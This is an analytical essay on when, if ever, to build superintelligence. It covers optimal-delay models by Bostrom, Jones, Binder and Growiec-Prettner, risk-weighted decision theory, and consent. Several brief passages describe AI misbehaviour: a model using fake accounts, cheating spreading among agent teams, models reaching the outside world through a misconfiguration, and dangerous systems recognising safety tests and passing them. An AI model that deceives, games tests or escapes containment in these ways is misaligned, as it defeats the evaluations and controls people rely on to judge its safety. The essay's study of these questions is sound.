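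The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology, and discover them sooner when it is used more widely. He points out that researchers can't easily predict in a laboratory how people will respond to AI. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change behaviour later, and AI may make students lazier in the short run but give them better ways to study in the long run.

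Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 35% chance of also doing harm of 3 in each period. On average it loses 0.05 per period, so a planner who could learn nothing would leave it alone. Now suppose the planner can find out whether it is harmful only by using it everywhere in the first period, and can then withdraw it. The planner loses 0.05 on average in the first period. In the second, there is a 65% chance that the technology has proved harmless and brings a benefit of 1, for an average gain of 0.65. The expected total is 0.60, so the planner should adopt the technology at once.

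In Gans's model, if nobody can withdraw the technology after adopting it, using it everywhere at once loses 0.05 in both periods. The planner could first try it at half scale, which gives a 50% chance of discovering any harm, and expand it if none appears. The planner can't undo the trial, but this approach still comes out ahead by 0.10 on average. An optimistic planner, who would adopt the technology everywhere at once if learning were impossible, instead starts more slowly in order to learn.

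Gans writes mostly about the harms of existing AI, and says that worries about catastrophe mainly concern more advanced systems. His argument can't justify launching a superintelligence to see whether it kills everyone, because nobody would be left to use the answer. It does count against halting all AI development while people study the problem. By running real systems, researchers discovered the fake accounts that Claude Mythos 5 used and the cheating that spreads through teams of agents. Stopping work on weaker systems might deprive builders of such lessons.

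It is uncertain how far those lessons apply to a much more capable system. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that builders need enough time at each stage of development to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. Automated alignment research would make each stage more productive, but it would still take time. On this view, builders learn from using today's systems and delay only the next step up.

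### How long is the best delay?

Bostrom gives the most detailed answer, in the same paper that compares building now with never building. He assumes that safety research reduces the chance of disaster by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes until superintelligence arrives. He takes the best launch date to be the one that gives people now alive the most expected years of life.

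Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the chance to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. But if people have 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of them die during that year, and 80% of those would have survived a launch, a loss of about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay Bostrom calculates is only 8.1 months.

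His exact formula says to launch when the chance of disaster has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r measures how quickly research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). With a 10% cut each year, r is about 0.105, and under the formula the builder should launch when the risk falls to about 19%. With a 50% cut each year, the builder should wait until the risk falls to about 3%.

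The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best delay, depending on the risk of launching today and how fast research reduces it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
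| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher initial risk always justifies at least as long a wait as a lower one. The longest waits are justified when research reduces the risk at a moderate speed. If progress is very slow, it is better to launch early, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. Waiting also achieves little after the first year or two if progress is very fast, because most of the danger has gone by then. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% should not wait at all if research cuts it by 1% a year, but should wait more than nine years if research cuts it by 10% a year, and less than two years if research cuts it by 90% a year.

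This model doesn't imply postponing the launch forever. People alive in ten years will also have decades ahead of them, but research will have reduced the risk by then. If the best delay is nine years today, it will be eight years a year from now.

Bostrom then varies his assumptions. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the centuries they might gain count for less. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay then grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 1.1 years, a smaller change than the difference between many of the entries in the table.

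### When to pause

The timing of a pause also matters. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom distinguishes the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. Until the system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker models and guess which findings will carry over. After that, they can study the system itself under controlled conditions, and perhaps get its help. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, until the easier problems are solved.

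A pause at that point would add more safety per month than a pause today. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In several, a planner who could also control the earlier stage would speed it up to reach the windfall sooner and then pause, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The weak point in this advice is its model, which puts all the danger at the launch. A superintelligence that builders are still studying might already be able to cause a disaster. If a misconfiguration gave it access to the outside world, as happened with Anthropic's models, the irreversible step would be creating the system, and the windfall would come only after that. Builders would then have to learn earlier, from weaker systems, where Bostrom expects slower progress, so his advice to hurry through that period would be wrong.

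So "swift to harbor" depends on being able to contain the system while people study it. Builders who aren't confident of that have more reason to follow the stage-by-stage approach and pause before creating each more capable system.

### Why tests call for a policy

All the delays above assume that the builder knows how risky the system is and how fast that risk will fall. In practice, tests may show that the system is safer or more dangerous than expected, and a builder committed to a fixed date can't respond to the results. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. If the evidence looked good in 2032, more people would die during the wait until 2040, for little benefit. Reaching 2040 would also be no reason to go ahead if the evidence still looked bad.

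Bostrom therefore models a builder who follows a policy, a rule for whether to launch or keep waiting given the test results so far. When the system first exists, its chance of causing a disaster is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work reduces this chance over time, and researchers run a new test each time it has fallen by another 20% of its previous value. The system's probability of failing each test equals its current chance of causing a disaster.

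The builder can learn a lot from even one such test. The seven possibilities average 50%, and leaving aside the safety work, passing one test lowers that average to about 20%, while failing one raises it to about 80%. Under the best policy, the builder usually launches within a year or two if the system passes and waits longer if it keeps failing. Compared with the best fixed delay, testing sometimes shortens the wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch, and it leaves people better off on average.

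These tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at confirming good ones. Bostrom notes that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, which would be a serious problem for Karl, whose break-even probability is 10%. The model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail the tests more often. If dangerous systems recognised the tests and passed them, a builder who followed the policy would launch sooner because of passes that were only weak evidence of safety.

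A policy also has to bind the people who make the decision. Bostrom describes two ways it could fail to do so. They might launch despite bad test results, which would make the tests useless, or they might keep finding reasons to delay a launch that the evidence supports. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

### Objections to the timing models

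Bostrom's paper shocked Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years. His main objection in his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, is that the paper counts only people now alive. Bostrom's earlier work had emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and extinction would prevent all of those lives.

Bostrom says that he is leaving future generations aside and that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström considers these caveats a way of avoiding responsibility. He expects readers to draw the bold conclusion that the world should hurry, and anyone who criticises it to hear that Bostrom only worked out what follows from one set of assumptions. He says the thought of policymakers taking the paper literally gives him nightmares.

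The best time to launch depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption about who counts. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had earlier asked when to launch if the aim is for humanity to survive. In that kind of model, ordinary deaths don't count, and waiting is dangerous only because something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, might wipe out humanity first. Suppose, for illustration, that this background risk is 0.1% a year and that a successful superintelligence would remove it. If launching today carried a 20% chance of disaster, the best delays under the two approaches would be as follows.

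| Yearly fall in risk | To maximise years of life for people now alive | To maximise humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none |
| 1% | none | 79 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

Bostrom's general pattern still holds, since very slow and very fast progress favour earlier launches than progress in between. But in the case where he would wait eight months, the wait is now nearly three decades. Neither column includes any risk aversion. Two people who agree about every probability and both go by averages could choose launch dates 28 years apart, just because one counts the survival of humanity and the other the lives of people now alive. A higher background risk would shorten the delays in the last column. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch with a risk of a few percent could be a rational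 gamble for humanity.

Häggström also argues that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being and ignores what they want. Bostrom does consider that people care about each other, but he thinks the effects roughly cancel out, because an old person might rather wait for a grandchild's sake while a young person might rather hurry for a grandparent's. This leaves out anyone who, like Häggström, cares about people not yet born. Häggström suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He hasn't surveyed them, but people often refuse gambles that would raise their life expectancy, and Bostrom himself mentions that few would bet their remaining years on a coin toss to double them. Häggström adds that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that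 Bostrom never mentions consent.

Other critics say that the model leaves out results worse than death, such as a world in which a few people use an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. If such results are likely enough, the risk would have to be lower before launching made sense. Critics also say the model gives too little weight to medicine that might extend life without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less harmful. If death rates fell by 90%, the best wait under Bostrom's simple formula would rise from 8.1 months to about 24 years, for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. He accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a long delay, though the effect is usually smaller in his fuller models, which discount later years of life.

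These objections are good reasons not to rely on any particular number of months or years in the paper, but they don't undermine its method, which can accommodate different values and death rates. Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could go wrong that the models leave out. Research might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards would be sudden. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Each of these would make waiting more harmful or less informative.

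### What kind of refusal does this support?

Option value supports delay until a builder has learned enough to decide. Karl should build once the evidence brings the chance of disaster clearly below 10%. He should wait while further evidence could still change his mind and is worth more than what he gives up to get it. If the evidence shows that the system has a 15% chance of disaster, he should leave it unbuilt, but he can keep looking for a safer design. Someone who wants to delay on these grounds should be able to say what research they are waiting for, what result would satisfy them, and who would check it.

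A permanent ban gives up the benefits even if the system turns out to be safe, so a builder who could learn more without sacrificing too much does better to keep the option of building it later. The concern that companies would find ways to declare any stated condition met is a reason for strict conditions and independent judges. It supports a ban with no end date only if nobody could be trusted to apply the conditions.

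The case for delay fails if nobody can learn anything useful without taking the risk itself. This could happen if studying weaker systems revealed too little about stronger ones, if dangerous systems reliably passed their tests, and if nobody could safely study a superintelligence after creating it. A builder would then have to choose between building now and never building. Karl, whose average is 8%, should build, while someone whose average is 15% should refuse for good. So people who think, as Hunt and Yampolskiy do, that controlling superintelligence is an unsolvable problem can't use the value of waiting to justify a permanent ban. They need to show that the chance of disaster is above the break-even point, or that people should refuse to build even when it is below.

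## How much of the disagreement is about risk tolerance?

Someone who can learn nothing more by waiting has to decide how large a chance of disaster to accept. People who want to build sometimes argue that the whole dispute comes down to this choice, and that nobody can be wrong about it. They have some good evidence, since thoughtful people have named very different limits on acceptable risk, and economists can produce almost any limit by changing one number that describes a preference.

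### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson imagined language models that could find the true quantum theory of gravity or explain what preceded the Big Bang. He called the highest chance of existential catastrophe that someone would accept in exchange for such answers their "Faust parameter", and said his own might be as high as 2%.

Some readers took Aaronson's Faust parameter of about 2% for his estimate of the danger. In his next post, he pointed out that he had never said it was. He then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2% too, and thought it at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. The Faust parameter is the risk he would accept to satisfy his curiosity, so it could stay at 2% even if he learned that the danger was 20%.

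An early commenter on the original post accepted Aaronson's 2% limit but called his position inconsistent, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%. The two disagree about how likely doom is, but they may have the same tolerance for risk.

The Faust parameter depends on both a person's risk tolerance and how much they want the answers. Someone with no interest in quantum gravity would set it near zero even if they were comfortable with risk. If Aaronson chose his 2% by expected value, he thinks the answers would make the future about 2% better.

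Everyone accepts some risk, including people who think AI companies are behaving recklessly. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would decline. But Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing them. He thinks even crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. He doesn't say exactly how much risk is acceptable, only that the limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and well below the current risk from AI, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

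The taxi passenger doesn't need to be risk averse to decline the offer. By accepting, someone with 40 years left to live would lose nearly five months of life on average to save five minutes. The offer is bad because the gain is so small, and nobody thinks the gain from superintelligence would be that small.

### Accepting 2% more than once

Häggström treats Aaronson's number as a threshold for halting AI development, which is broader than the trade Aaronson described. He then warns against applying such a threshold to each new model separately. If a company may take a 2% risk with one release, it may presumably do so with the next, and so may its competitors. The chance that humanity survives n releases is then

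0.98ⁿ,

which is about 82% after 10 releases and 50% after 34. To keep the total risk over 34 releases down to 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

This calculation assumes that every release carries a 2% risk, whatever happened before. If the danger came mostly from something all the models share, such as a flaw in how companies train them, surviving many releases would be some evidence that the flaw wasn't fatal. That evidence would be weak, though, because later models could do things that earlier ones couldn't.

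Häggström is right about what people get in return for the risk. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk once, in exchange for all the answers. A company that took a 2% risk with every model would get only a small part of that benefit each time.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Accepting a small risk over and over isn't always a mistake. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, Jones, 2024), Jones models a social planner who might do it knowingly. The planner has to decide how long to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, everyone's consumption rises by 10%, but there is some chance that the AI ends humanity.

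To compare the two, Jones needs to know how much people value being alive. Economists estimate this from how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Their estimate for Americans is about $250,000 per year of life. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% for each year the AI runs. Running it for a year then causes an average loss of 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption and a gain of 10%, so the planner switches it on. If the risk is 2%, the average loss is 12%, so the planner leaves it off.

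If the planner does switch the AI on, they will eventually switch it off. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, but they still lose everything if they die. So a year of life becomes worth more and more years of consumption. When it is worth ten, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is 1% × 10 = 10%, which cancels the gain, and the planner stops.

How soon this happens depends on gamma (γ), a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, the value to them of one more dollar falls to 1/2^γ of what it was. That is a half if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. When gamma is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. When gamma is above 1, there is a ceiling on well-being that no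 amount of wealth can break through. If gamma is 2, for instance, and c is consumption as a multiple of today's, Jones's formula for the well-being in a year of life is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Today c is 1, so a year of life is worth 6. Infinite wealth would raise that only to 7.

With a 1% yearly risk of extinction and a gamma of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that humanity dies out. With a gamma of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%. With a gamma of 3, the planner stops after less than two and a half years, with a total risk of about 2%.

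So a difference in taste can turn a 2% limit into a 33% one, which is good evidence for the view that the dispute is about preferences. But beliefs about the risk matter just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner with log utility goes from using the AI for forty years to never using it, and the planners with higher gammas leave it off too. Jones assumes that all of them value a year of life today at six years of consumption, so they all switch the AI on if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%, and leave it off otherwise, with gamma affecting only when they stop using it.

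Jones says his yearly risk figures are "completely made up", and that both 1% and 2% are surely within the range of uncertainty. A planner who didn't know which figure was right wouldn't know whether to run the AI for decades or not at all, even if the planner's preferences were clear.

### Wealth and longer lives

In a second model, Jones assumes that the AI brings a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt it. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the AI might also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

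| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

These limits come from the same kind of calculation as the break-even probability in the worked example. Jones's formula adds up well-being over all future years, giving later years less weight. With a gamma of 2, the total is 325 without the AI and 341.7 if the AI speeds up growth, so the limit is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If the AI also halves mortality, the total rises to 458 and the limit to 29%.

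Even immediate, infinite wealth would raise the limit only from 4.9% to 7.1% for a gamma of 2, and from 1.9% to 2.6% for a gamma of 3. Longer lives would raise it much more because their value to people isn't capped the way the value of wealth is. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

People's beliefs about what AI will do, as well as their risk tolerance, can affect how much risk they accept. Someone with a gamma of 3 who became convinced that AI would double life expectancy would go from accepting a 1.9% risk to accepting 26.5%, with no change in preferences. Someone who expected only faster growth, and whose gamma fell from 3 to 2, would go from 1.9% to 4.9%. Whether superintelligence would double life expectancy is a medical question that people can get wrong.

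None of these limits is precise. Economists can observe what people pay to avoid small risks today, but nobody has observed how much people would enjoy being 55 times richer. Jones also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse and would set lower limits.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

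Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers his own comparison with heart surgery, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home safely, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

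His 97% threshold, which compares 40 more years of life with 1,400, is a simple version of this argument. The general rule is that launching a superintelligence now, rather than never, gives people more good years on average if the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates from his timing formula, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life without superintelligence and after a successful launch. The 97% figure comes from setting q₁ equal to q₀, so that a successful launch makes life longer but no better.

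The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would give people 1,400 more years of life. If people had only 60 more years with it and 40 without it, the threshold would fall to 33%. Two people who both put the risk at 50% and judged by average years of life would therefore give opposite advice if one expected a cure for ageing and the other didn't.

The calculation also assumes that the last of the 1,400 years is worth as much as the first. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in his later models by using a gamma for years of life rather than consumption. Studies in health economics suggest values between about 0.15 and 0.35. With those values in his simple comparison, and the 40 and 1,400 years treated as certain, the threshold falls only to between 90% and 95%. It would take a value of about 0.9 to lower it to 30%. However, people in those studies were not thinking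 about living for a thousand years, so the estimates may not apply.

Bostrom doesn't regard a 97% risk as acceptable. When a critic said he did, he replied that this was highly misleading, because the calculation shows only that launching below that level of risk raises life expectancy. The critic had pointed out that the same calculation would approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find horrifying. Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out many important things, including how benefits and harms are distributed, and that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress.

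For someone who cares about humanity's future, a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than the critic's deal, because the 3% of people who survive the deal could have descendants. That person would set a lower limit on acceptable extinction risk than Bostrom's simple model does, even if they were just as willing to gamble.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a very different result from Jones. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner weighs economic growth of 30% a year against a chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. With log utility, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% with a gamma of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and to about 0.001% with a gamma of 2.

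This is weaker support than it seems for the claim that taste decides everything, because changing gamma in these calculations also changes how much a year of life is worth today. Jones fixes that value at six years of consumption, whatever the gamma. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that their planner with a gamma of 1.5 values a year of life at about 430 years of consumption. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses. Putting Jones's value into their formula and changing nothing else raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

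So most of the gap comes from the different values they put on life, and Jones's better matches how people behave. Growiec and Prettner could reply that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths. They suggest that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own lives, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for everyone's death. That view is reasonable, but it is about how bad extinction is, and someone could hold it without being cautious in general.

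They also show that someone can accept a high risk and still want very much to reduce it. Their planner with log utility, who would go ahead at a 45% risk if there were no other way, would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. A society with that tolerance for risk would still spend enormous sums on safety if the spending reduced the risk.

### Caution as a separate attitude

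Economists usually call gamma a measure of risk aversion. Someone for whom extra money quickly loses its value will turn down many gambles, because the winnings would add less to their well-being than the losses would take away. But Jones's planner simply averages well-being across the possible futures, with no extra caution about risk. Growiec and Prettner add that gamma also describes how evenly people want to spread consumption over time. They see no obvious reason why someone who likes a steady income should also be especially careful about extinction.

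The philosopher Lara Buchak separates caution from the worth of outcomes in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble with two possible results, her rule starts from the worse one and adds part of the difference between them:

value = worse + r(q) × (better − worse).

Here q is the probability of the better result, and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the person judges a gamble by its average value. If r(q) = q², the person gives the better result less weight than its probability, so they would value a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing at $25, even if every dollar were worth the same to them.

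Suppose Ruth, who is sure that the chance of disaster is 8%, has this second attitude. The chance of success is 92%, and 0.92² is about 0.85, so building is worth about 85 to her. Not building is worth 90, so she refuses. Her limit is the risk p at which (1 − p)² = 0.9, which is about 5%. Her refusal is a matter of risk tolerance, because she still values success at 100 and disaster at 0 and hasn't changed her mind about any probability.

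Applying the same attitude to Jones's and Bostrom's figures gives the following limits.

| Case | Going by averages | Squaring the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 5% |
| Jones, gamma about 1, growth only | 35% | 19% |
| Jones, gamma 2, growth only | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Jones, gamma 2, growth and longer lives | 29% | 16% |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years against 40 | 97% | 83% |

In most of these cases, caution cuts the limit roughly in half. The limit varies much more between rows, depending on what people expect a superintelligence to bring and how much they would value it.

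We can't tell someone's attitude to risk from the single number they name. Aaronson's 2% could come from a person who goes by averages and thinks answers to the great questions would make the future 2% better, or from one who squares the chance of success and thinks the answers would make it 4% better.

Followers of Savage reject Buchak's rule because it violates the sure-thing principle. They treat risk tolerance as part of how people value outcomes, so in their view two people who agree on every probability and on the worth of every outcome have nothing left to disagree about. The dispute can therefore be purely about attitudes to risk only if something like Buchak's theory is right.

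### If everyone agreed on the probability

If everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was 8%, much of the disagreement would remain. With the values in the worked example, someone who goes by averages would build, and Ruth, with her new caution, would refuse. But Jones's planner with a gamma of 2 would also refuse if the AI brought only wealth, and would build if it brought longer lives too. Bostrom's simple comparison favours building by a wide margin. These last three cases do not differ in caution. People might also disagree about whether to wait for more evidence, or whether anyone may impose such a risk on others without asking them.

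People who give similar estimates of the risk sometimes act differently. In a list of estimates that Growiec and Prettner collected, Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of doom at about 20%, and Dario Amodei puts it at 10–25%. Bengio signed a call in 2023 to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems, while Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds them.

Pairs like this are the best evidence that risk tolerance matters, since different estimates can't easily explain their choices. But Amodei may also expect larger benefits than Bengio does, or believe that less careful companies would build the same systems anyway. To isolate the effect of risk tolerance, one would have to ask both of them how much they value each outcome and what they think would happen if Anthropic stopped.

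The number they agreed on would matter too. In the worked example, Ruth and someone who goes by averages would make the same choice if they both believed the chance of disaster was 0.1%, or if they both believed it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk lead to different choices only if the chance is between about 5% and 10%.

### If everyone had the same attitude to risk

Suppose instead that everyone decides by average outcomes but keeps their own estimate of the danger. The table compares five estimates from Growiec and Prettner's list with limits from Jones and Bostrom. The "superforecasters" are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The estimates are rough, and not all of them are answers to exactly the same question.

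| Estimated chance of doom | Jones, growth only (limit 4.9%) | Jones, longer lives too (limit 29%) | Bostrom (limit 97%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, below 0.01% | build | build | build |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | build | build | build |
| Yoshua Bengio, 20% | refuse | build | build |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 50% | refuse | refuse | build |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, above 95% | refuse | refuse | too close to call |

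Both Jones columns use a gamma of 2. Within each column, everyone has the same attitude to risk and the same values, but they still disagree about whether to build. The columns differ in the benefits people expect, which can change the decision. Bengio's estimate leads to refusal if AI would only make people richer, but to building if it would also double their lifespans.

Moral views would divide people as well. Jones gives more weight to the distant future in a version where the AI brings infinite wealth. If the AI doesn't lengthen lives, the limit for a gamma of 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction now destroys more of what the planner cares about. If it also halves mortality, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. So two people who care a great deal about future generations could still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about what AI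 will do for health.

Someone who thinks risk tolerance is the main issue could object that squaring the chance of success reflects fairly mild caution. If Ruth raised it to the tenth power instead, her limit in the worked example would fall to about 1%, and that much caution would change the decision for anyone whose estimate lay between 1% and 10%. But she would then value a 50% chance of winning $1,000 at about $1, and few people are that cautious.

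Even that much caution wouldn't make LeCun and Yudkowsky, who are at opposite ends of the list, agree. With the values in the worked example, LeCun would refuse to build only if he gave a 99.99% chance of success less weight than someone who decides by expected value gives a 90% chance. Yudkowsky would build only if he gave a chance of less than 5% at least as much weight as that person gives a 90% chance.

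## Whose risk tolerance should count when everyone bears the risk?

In Häggström's analogy, a taxi driver wants to jump his taxi over an opening drawbridge, but he asks his passengers first and waits if they refuse. In August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström pointed out that its head, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives the release might put at risk.

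A climber who accepts a 2% chance of dying on a mountain risks only their own life, but builders of superintelligence would be choosing a level of risk for everyone. So even if the dispute were only about risk tolerance, the builders could not win it just by saying that theirs is high. They would also need to explain why it should apply to everyone else.

### A veto or a vote

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a risky operation. If the same rule applied to superintelligence, everyone on Earth would have to consent before anyone could build it. Somebody will always refuse, so the rule would amount to a ban.

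The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson discussed this problem in 2006. As Häggström reports, giving each person a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people, and so stop most of the technological progress that has made societies rich. But Hansson thought that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Wong examined the same problem in 2016 for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI, because it too could affect virtually everyone.

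A veto also lets a healthy person block the launch of a superintelligence without letting a dying person block the decision to wait. Many people would reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. That may be right, but someone could believe it whatever they thought about consent.

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit engineering projects on this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require voters who understood AI risk and elections in which it was a central issue. He thinks builders would need such consent even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

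Voting gives the dying and the healthy an equal say, so it avoids the one-sidedness of a veto. But it doesn't answer Hansson's complaint, because the losing side still can't opt out. Democracies often impose risks on people who voted against taking them, but the losers can usually try to reverse the decision at the next election, which would be impossible after an extinction. Elections are also national, and a majority of American voters would speak for a country with about 4% of the people at risk. Häggström's later demand for a solid majority of the world's population would fix this, but no existing institution could hold such a vote.

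### Choosing on behalf of strangers

Builders who can't ask everyone might try to choose the way those people would want. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives the example of a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The average loss from the gamble is 1.8 years, which is slightly better, but a reasonable patient might still prefer the certain loss. Someone who has to choose for the patient could use their own attitude to risk, follow the patient's, or apply some standard attitude to everyone.

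Lara Buchak, whose theory of caution gave Ruth her 5% limit, thinks that when we choose for someone else, we should follow their attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) retells Buchak's main example. An acquaintance has hurt a muscle, and you can't tell whether it is in spasm or pulled. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would help a pulled muscle but leave a spasm moderately painful. You might gamble on heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

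Buchak's reason is that people who end up worse off can demand a stronger justification. If you used heat and your acquaintance is now in agony, the fact that heat would have greatly relieved a spasm is a weak justification.

Buchak also suggests that a reasonable person can care at most roughly five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half. Ruth, who squares the chance of success, cares three times as much. One simple way to get Buchak's figure is to raise the chance of success to the power of about 2.6. Compared with using the unadjusted chance, this lowers the highest acceptable chance of disaster in the worked example from 10% to 4%. For Jones's planner with a gamma of 2, who expects only faster growth, it falls from 4.9% to 1.9%, and Bostrom's 97% falls to about 75%.

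If Buchak is right, builders must accept less risk for other people than they might accept for themselves, but her principle doesn't forbid building.

Other philosophers dispute parts of this. Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even when their own choice would be rational and well informed. Scharding argues that it would be unworkable to honour every individual's attitude to a public risk, and proposes that such a risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude would accept it. Appeals to intuition don't settle the matter, and experiments haven't found a shared rule. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a review of many studies in which people's decisions for others had little to do with what they predicted those others would decide.

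Mogensen raises a harder problem for choices that affect a group. Suppose that two people each have a well-being of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Their total would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed. But if both weight a chance of winning by its square, each values the toss at ¼ × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Anyone choosing for them must either turn down a certain increase in the total or overrule them both. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* argues that Buchak's own approach leads to overruling preferences that every rational person involved shares.

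In the coin toss, one person wins what the other loses. Extinction is simpler in that respect, because if a superintelligence kills everyone, everyone now alive loses together. If they all had the same to gain and lose, a risk too high for each of them would also be too high for the group, but their interests differ a great deal.

### Who gains from an earlier launch?

Bostrom calculates the best launch date for the average person, who has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. The same formula gives very different dates for people with more or fewer years left. The table assumes, as before, that success brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years and that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

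| Years left without superintelligence | Launch when the risk falls to | Best wait if the risk is now 20% | Best wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | none | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |

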